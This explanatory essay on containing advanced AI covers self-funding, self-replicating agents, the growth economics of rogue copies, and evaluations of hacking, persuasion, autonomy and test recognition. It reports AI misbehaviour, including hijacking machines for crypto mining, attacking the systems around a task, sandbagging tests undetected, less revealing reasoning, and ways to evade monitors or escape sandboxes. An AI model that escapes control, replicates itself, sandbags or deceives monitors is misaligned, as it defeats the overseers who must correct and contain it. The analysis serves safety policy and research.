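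An agent that hijacks machines instead of renting them pays no rent, so its growth, like a worm's, depends mainly on whether it breaks into new machines faster than owners remove it from the ones it has already taken. But most office computers are too weak to run a leading model, so the agent would need data-centre machines. Their owners have good reason to notice when somebody else is using them, as Alibaba's developers noticed ROME's mining.

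Few real figures are available to put into the formula. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly $29 a day. They also cite an estimate from the AI company MiniMax that running its M2.5 model costs about a dollar an hour, or $24 a day. An agent with those earnings and costs would have about $5 a day left, before paying for storage and transaction fees. But $29 a day would cover less than a tenth of the rent on the eight processors in the example. A model service can charge little because many customers share its machines. An agent operating independently of any such service has to pay for whole machines and needs enough paid work to keep them busy.

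### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes an average, which is a poor guide to what happens to a single copy. In the first row of the table, a lone agent with no savings needs 20 days to pay for its first copy. With a 3% chance of shutdown each day, it has about a 54% chance of lasting that long. Many escapes would therefore fail even when the condition for growth holds. Releasing a hundred copies at once, or one copy with plenty of money, would largely avoid this early risk.

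The formula also assumes that people find copies one at a time. Copies of the same agent are likely to share habits and software, so a method that finds one may find most of them. At 2% a day, the number of copies roughly triples in two months. If a coordinated search then removed 80% of them, about two-thirds of the original number would be left. Searches like that every two months would shrink the population, even if they never found every copy. But the population would start to grow again as soon as the searches stopped, and the surviving copies would tend to be the hardest to find.

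Growth can't continue at the same rate forever. At 2% a day, one copy would become about 1,400 in a year and 1.9 million in two years. Those 1.9 million copies would spend more than $700 million a day on rent. Long before then, they would compete with one another for work and hardware, which would lower their earnings and raise their costs. The formula can show whether a small group would grow, but not how large it would become.

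### How much agents can already do

METR studied this danger, which it called "rogue replication", in 2024. In its threat model, a model's weights get out of its developer's control, and the copies earn money, buy hardware, and hide well enough to avoid removal. METR judged that no outside obstacle would decisively prevent a large population of such agents, though no model at the time could do everything this required.

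In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that separately measure the abilities an AI agent would need to copy itself. Leading models could rent cloud machines and copy weights out of poorly secured computers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves.

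The institute later reported that success on component tasks of this kind had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but cautioned that models might not succeed at them in real-world conditions. Part of the difficulty is that an agent has to complete every step. If replication took six steps and an agent had a 60% chance of completing each, its chance of completing all six would be about 5%. If it could retry each step ten times, it would almost certainly succeed. Its chances therefore depend on whether it can recover from failures. It can retype a mistyped command, but a failed identity check may lead a company to close the account and warn others.

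Newer experiments by Anthropic showed that agents can set up a model to run on different hardware and replicate across a network, according to Tom's Hardware. This makes copying less of an obstacle than it was for the models of early 2025. The experiments don't show that an agent could pay for the machines or keep them once somebody was trying to remove it.

Earning a steady income may be the hardest part. Qu and colleagues say that agents can already earn enough to cover their costs on a range of benchmark tasks. But most benchmarks give an agent one task at a time in an unchanging setting. A real business has to find customers, deal with several websites and cope when prices change. Many platforms ban automated accounts. Strangers can also plant instructions that trick an agent into giving away its money, and the agent has no bank to reverse the payment. An agent that rewrites its own methods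 after a bad week may break something that was working.

Anyone can already buy the parts of a sovereign agent, including wallets, cloud servers and payment systems for machines. ITWeb therefore argues that what separates today's agents from sovereign ones is "procurement, not research", but making the parts work together for months while other people interfere is harder than this suggests. CNAS, a think tank, claims that "if sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon" (quoted in Hermes, 2026, *Guilty On Two Counts*, a blog post in the voice of an AI). The trend in the component tests makes "soon" reasonable for copying, but the evidence is much weaker for an agent that supports itself over a long period.

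### Where a difference in kind would begin

Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents "a qualitatively new class of AI systems". The claim is easier to defend for these agents than for agents in general, because the harm they cause could grow, their creators could not recall them, and stopping them would take outside help.

Under the growth condition, a population of agents dies out if people remove copies faster than the agents can pay for new ones, however capable each copy is. If people remove them slightly more slowly than that, the population grows until something else limits it. An infectious disease likewise spreads only if each patient infects more than one other person on average. Dying out and spreading are different in kind, but which one happens depends on the agent's surroundings as well as the agent itself. Software that would die out in a year when hardware is expensive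 and defenders are alert could spread once hardware is cheaper and defenders are less watchful.

The cost of running a model, part of the "leash" that Rob T. Lee described, is one of several things that make growth difficult. Ball calls this the only limit on replication that comes from the nature of AI itself, and he thinks most other limits will have to come from people and their institutions. A worm can survive for years on neglected machines, but a sovereign agent that stops earning has to pay for computing from its savings or run on stolen hardware.

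Competition is another obstacle. Ball expects so many agents to look for online piecework that the pay will barely cover their running costs. In the formula, *w* would then be close to *c*, leaving almost nothing for new copies.

Sovereign agents may do even worse than this in lawful markets. In the example, a group that loses 3% of its copies a day must spend an average of $36 a day per copy on replacements to keep its numbers steady, so each copy must earn $420 a day. A company running the same model on the same hardware doesn't have to replace copies that other people have shut down. It could charge as little as $384 a day plus its overheads, and could undercut the sovereign agents if those overheads were less than $36 a day.

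The same reasoning suggests that surviving agents may often be criminal, because lawful companies don't compete for income from crime. Ball thinks many sovereign agents will commit crimes, such as hacking companies or searching large datasets for secrets that people would pay to keep hidden. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built for a harmless business could drift into fraud if it kept adjusting its methods towards whatever paid best. They think good alignment would make this less likely but could not rule it out.

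The last difficulty is that an agent has to spend its money somewhere. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet through the currency's own rules, because whoever holds the keys controls the funds. But a hosting company can refuse the payment, ask for proof of identity, or close an account when it sees a suspicious pattern in how a machine is being set up. Each of these measures either makes a new copy more expensive or increases the share of copies that people shut down.

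Qu and colleagues answer that central control of this kind "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can move to another provider or country. They add that even a few sovereign agents could matter, as early botnets did. They concede a lot with the first point, since an agent that exists but can't multiply is much less dangerous than one that can. The second point is fair if those few agents are skilled at hacking, because they could do serious damage without many copies and, with stolen machines, wouldn't need a willing hosting company. Payments and hosting still give defenders considerable power over agents that have to buy everything they use.

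### Preventing sovereign agents or learning to identify them

Ball believes sovereign agents are inevitable. Customers want some of the abilities these agents need, such as working for long periods without supervision, and he thinks others will probably come with greater intelligence. Alignment might make one company's agents less inclined to seek independence, but nobody can impose it on every developer, and some people intend to release sovereign agents.

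These are good reasons to expect that somebody will eventually create a sovereign agent, but they don't show that there will be many. Ball says it is deeply unclear how many could support themselves, and that there may be few if working independently is unprofitable.

Ball opposes a complete ban on sovereign agents. Some might do useful, lawful work, and he thinks a ban would push them towards crime, as he thinks the war on drugs made the drug trade worse. He wants every agent to carry a permanent identifier, similar to an American's Social Security number. Most identifiers would lead back to a person responsible for the agent. An agent with no such person could still trade, but if it committed crimes, businesses would refuse to deal with it and the authorities would freeze its assets. People would need identifiers too. Ball wants to protect anonymous speech, but he would not allow anonymous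 access to large amounts of computing power or anonymous orders for synthetic DNA.

Ball also considers linking the identifier to the model. If enough agents running on one model committed crimes, every sovereign agent that used it would lose access to the lawful economy. He hopes this would give the AI systems that will soon do much of the research at AI companies a reason to align their successors well. The incentive would work only if those systems cared what happened to later sovereign agents, which is a lot to assume. He would also, by default, keep sovereign agents from buying property or operating heavy machinery.

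In the table, an agent that earns $444 a day lawfully and has a 3% daily chance of shutdown increases its number of copies by 2% a day. One that earns $624 a day from fraud and has a 10% daily chance of shutdown increases its number by 10% a day. Under Ball's plan, permission to work lawfully would not be enough to make honest agents spread faster than fraudulent ones. People would also have to shut down more than 18% of the fraudulent copies a day, or freeze enough of their money to have the same effect. The identifiers would help only if hosting companies and payment services refused agents without them, because a criminal agent has no reason to carry one. Ball admits that nobody is close to building such a system.

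CNAS puts more emphasis on prevention. According to Digi24, its eight recommendations include asking developers and government agencies to test for sovereign agents and to build secure environments for studying them. It wants new laws to strengthen identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems, and it wants people who release sovereign agents to be liable for the harm those agents cause. Hayum says the United States must also prepare to limit what sovereign agents can do if prevention fails.

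Liability is useful when investigators can find a person to hold responsible. Qu and colleagues consider what a court could do once an agent has changed its methods, made copies and lost touch with its creator. One option is to give the agent a limited legal status, so that it could be sued, fined or required to carry insurance. They warn that people might then use their agents to avoid liability themselves. They would therefore let courts seize an agent's funds and still hold responsible anyone who helped deploy it or profited from it.

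Ball and CNAS would both rely on identity checks and control over money, so they agree more than the words "inevitable" and "prevention" suggest. They disagree most clearly about models with freely available weights. CNAS wants the United States to lead international efforts to limit their release. Ball says banning them would not solve the problem, and that people might even want more of them for self-defence.

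No single company can cut off every copy of a freely available model, and nobody can recall the model after its release. Limits on releasing model weights would therefore do nothing about models that are already public, and they would need the cooperation of every country with a capable developer. But even a delay could be valuable. If companies have a new model for a year before its weights become public, they can use it to find and fix the security flaws that an agent running on it would exploit. Whether a year is enough depends on how quickly hosting companies, banks and ordinary businesses install the fixes.

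## Which capabilities make containment hard

Four abilities make an AI system harder to keep within its limits: finding security flaws, influencing people, working for long periods without help, and telling a test from real use. AI models have become much better at finding flaws, and security fixes help only until somebody finds an unfixed one.

In measurements from 2026, models improved gradually on most tests, but their success against one particular set of defences could still jump from zero to 100% between one model and the next. The measurements don't show one definite level of ability at which containment fails. If there were such a level, developers could measure their distance from it and stop in time.

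### Finding security flaws

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built simulated company networks for AI agents to attack. Taking over one of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to finish a second network, in 3 of 10 attempts.

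With only ten attempts each, luck could account for the rise from three to six. But even a real rise of that size wouldn't need a large improvement at each step. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. A model that finishes 3 times in 10 succeeds at about 96.3% of steps, and one that finishes 6 times in 10 succeeds at about 98.4%. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would finish only about 3 times in 100. Steady improvement at individual steps can therefore look like a sudden jump to the people defending a network.

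Neither network had active defenders, so AISI built a harder one called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and a model solved it on first use, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI announced the result on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The run counts below come from Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

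| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, and one important Windows defence was off. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably get into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

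Both Astra models can break into the network, but the difference in their speed would matter more if a security team were monitoring it. If the team had a 10% chance of noticing an attack in each hour, the slower model's 42.6-hour attack would have about a 1% chance of finishing unnoticed, and the faster model's 15.4-hour attack would have about a 20% chance.

OpenAI had already named GPT-6 Astra in September as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of two levels in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. (A system is hardened if its owners have taken extra care to secure it.) In expert-led tests,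 Astra escaped a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. Since most boxes are sandboxes, this result is more directly relevant to containment than the network tests are.

The security company Irregular also tested Astra, and its findings differed from OpenAI's. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports Irregular's judgment that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that its successes "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both companies may be right, because there is no agreed scale for how hardened a target is. Irregular also scored Astra at 52% for evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If that result holds elsewhere, models have recently become much better at getting through barriers but not much better at avoiding notice, so monitoring is more useful than another barrier.

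Developers still control the most capable models, so they can monitor them and cut them off. Haigh expects that to change during 2027, because models with freely available weights lag the leading ones by about four to six months. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

### Influencing people

A perfect sandbox doesn't help if the person in charge of it agrees to open it, as the first two guards did in role-plays where Yudkowsky played the AI. Each guard had to talk to him for at least two hours but could win just by refusing, and the rules barred him from offering anything of value in the real world. He later played three more games for stakes of thousands of dollars, and reported in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008) that he won one and lost two.

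Playing the AI, Yudkowsky persuaded volunteers to let him out in three of five games. The transcripts are unpublished, and there is no way to know how typical the volunteers were. They also knew that letting him out would do no harm, so a real guard would have more reason to refuse. But a capable AI might argue better than Yudkowsky and could try as often as people were willing to talk to it.

Controlled comparisons are more informative. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are the stronger evidence, because donating is a greater sacrifice than telling a researcher that you have changed your mind.

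After this finding, the evidence leans against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. The finding doesn't refute the prediction, because they were writing about people acting against their own interests, and a donor may be glad to have given.

Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of talking a guard into breaking the rules in any one conversation, and an AI with a threefold advantage has a 3 in 1,000 chance. Over 300 conversations, the person has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once and the AI about 59%. Nobody knows whether an advantage in fundraising carries over to guards who expect manipulation.

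Organisations can also make persuasion harder without making anyone more resistant to it. If the delivery firm required two people to approve any change to the planner's limits, and the AI had to persuade each separately, its chance of success per attempt would fall from 3 in 1,000 to 9 in a million. The drop would be smaller if an argument that persuaded the first person was more likely to persuade the second.

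### Working for a long time without help

Escaping containment usually takes many attempts and means recovering from many mistakes. METR measures how long models can keep working towards a result with its *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, so a model may finish a ten-hour task much faster than that. METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and around three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, before a correction that lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. It reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview that spring.

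METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, it fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This requires enough tasks that the model often fails. When the model succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond them, and the estimate depends mostly on the curve shape that METR assumed.

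AISI has had the same problem with its own hacking tests. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and none would take longer than 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. If we count them as six independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on such tasks runs from about 61% to 100%. Both organisations can be confident that horizons have become long, but not that one recent model's horizon is twice another's.

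The trend is clearer than the latest values. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or about a 2.8-fold increase each year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or about a sixfold increase each year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. AISI estimates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on general software work.

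A limit on running time constrains models with long horizons more than these figures might suggest, because long work uses resources. AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times as many. A firm that limited each task to 2.5 million tokens would probably prevent an attack of that kind, provided its agents couldn't pass their work to one another as the agents did in the Hugging Face case.

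### Recognising tests

If a model can tell a test from real use, it may behave well only in the test. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI cautioned in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider it alongside findings on whether the model recognises tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that when researchers pushed Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so undetected.

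Unlike the other three, this ability affects the evidence about all of them. A developer that underestimates a model's hacking skill may not contain it securely enough. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning contained less incriminating information than its predecessor's, so reading that reasoning is now a less reliable way to detect the problem.

### A theorem about harmful programs

Some writers claim that no amount of measurement could make containment safe, and they cite a mathematical proof. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no single procedure can, for every program and input, finish and correctly decide whether running that program on that input would harm people.

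Their proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect harm checker existed. We could take any harmless calculation and add an instruction to do something harmful once the calculation finishes. The combined program would do harm only if the calculation stopped, so the checker's answer would reveal whether it stops. This would work for any calculation, so the checker would solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable.

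For example, the delivery firm's planner might contain a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it deletes the customer list. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists, and a perfect checker would have to answer that question to determine whether the customer list was safe.

This proof does not depend on how intelligent a program is. It applies to ordinary office software as much as to a superhuman AI, yet people can still use office software. The theorem also allows for a checker that approves only the programs it can prove safe and rejects everything else. It would reject some harmless programs, but the firm could refuse to run the prime number search without knowing how it would end.

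Turing's result does not apply to a machine with a fixed amount of memory, because it assumes that memory can grow without limit. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states. If nothing enters it from outside, each state determines the next one. Within 2ⁿ steps, the machine must therefore either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle forever. Watching it for that long would show everything it could ever do, so its behaviour is decidable in principle.

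For a machine with 3 bits, that means watching at most 8 steps. With 300 bits, the limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. The firm's computer, at 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ seconds to run through them, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The planner's 10 billion weights take up 160 billion bits if each weight uses 16 bits.

A limit on running time helps more. If the planner always stops after one minute, the firm can run a copy on a sealed machine for one minute and see what it does with that morning's addresses. But the result holds only for those addresses. A firm with 1,000 customers could give the planner about 6 × 10⁷¹ different sets of forty addresses, and once the planner reads live web pages, the firm can't list the possible inputs at all.

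Neither piece of mathematics settles whether people can contain a particular system. The theorem concerns all programs at once, but the firm has only one planner to check and can choose a design that makes checking easy. It could pass the planner's output through a small filter that accepts only an ordering of the forty addresses. Nothing else would get through, however capable the planner was, although the order could still carry a hidden message of up to 159 bits, or about 20 characters. Decidability in principle doesn't help either, because a check that would outlast the universe is of no practical use.

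Engineers have more hope of proving something about the barrier than about the AI system behind it, because the barrier can be far smaller. In 2009, Australian researchers completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, behaves exactly as its specification requires. The proof assumes that the hardware works properly, and it can't rule out a person deciding to let the AI system out.

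### Levels at which developers promise to act

Without a general proof, developers rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from September 2025, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from February 2026. These documents change often. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

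| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber ability | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or attacks hardened targets in new ways | No formal threshold | Helps attackers enough to add severe harm |
| Autonomy | No formal threshold, but studies long-range autonomy and self-replication | People rely heavily on the system, and it has broad access to sensitive assets and some ability to act covertly | Understands its situation and can act covertly enough that it might undermine human control |
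| AI research | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automates the research, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, leading research teams | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates the work of any Google team that improves AI |
| Promise | High: no release until safeguards are sufficient. Critical: safeguards during development too | Publishes risk reports and safety goals, with no unconditional pause | Reviews the case for safety before release and, for AI research, before wide internal use |

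A model at the High level of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* can't harm the public through OpenAI's products if the company doesn't release it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not left their developer's hardware, so withholding a release would not have stopped them. At the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development, whatever the company plans to do with the model. OpenAI's own leaders decide which safeguards are sufficient, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a committee of the board.

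OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how hard it can be to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In August it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and by September it had decided that Astra was. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections, and at first planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced hacking abilities.

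Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing development if it didn't have adequate safeguards for its next models. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that version 3.0 of the policy dropped that pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. That is a reasonable worry, but the new condition removes the promise when commercial pressure to continue is strongest.

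Anthropic now publishes goals with target dates in place of the old pledge. One was to build an internal method that could match outside testers working for rewards at finding ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Such a goal improves safety but doesn't commit the company to stop if it misses the goal.

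On 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, Barkha Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic's own policy is now mostly voluntary, and Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block both releases and internal training.

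Nearly all the thresholds in the table concern ability. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical on a computer with no internet connection, because the definition describes what the model could do with the right tools. Anthropic's threshold for autonomy is the main exception, since it also depends on access. A model that is below it on a sealed test machine could cross it once staff let the model manage the company's servers. Google DeepMind's threshold for faster AI research depends partly on use, because it requires that AI progress has actually accelerated.

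The promised safeguards, by contrast, mostly limit access. They determine who may use the model, which networks it can reach and how well the company protects its weights. This works while the developer controls both the model and its surroundings, but less well for the delivery firm, which could give its planner a payment account and an open internet connection without the planner crossing any threshold based on ability alone.

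OpenAI has proposed thresholds for how far AI may exceed human ability. All leading developers would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as ability grows.

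OpenAI would base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between developers and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. The scores also don't reflect whether a model has money, an internet connection or access to its own weights. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.
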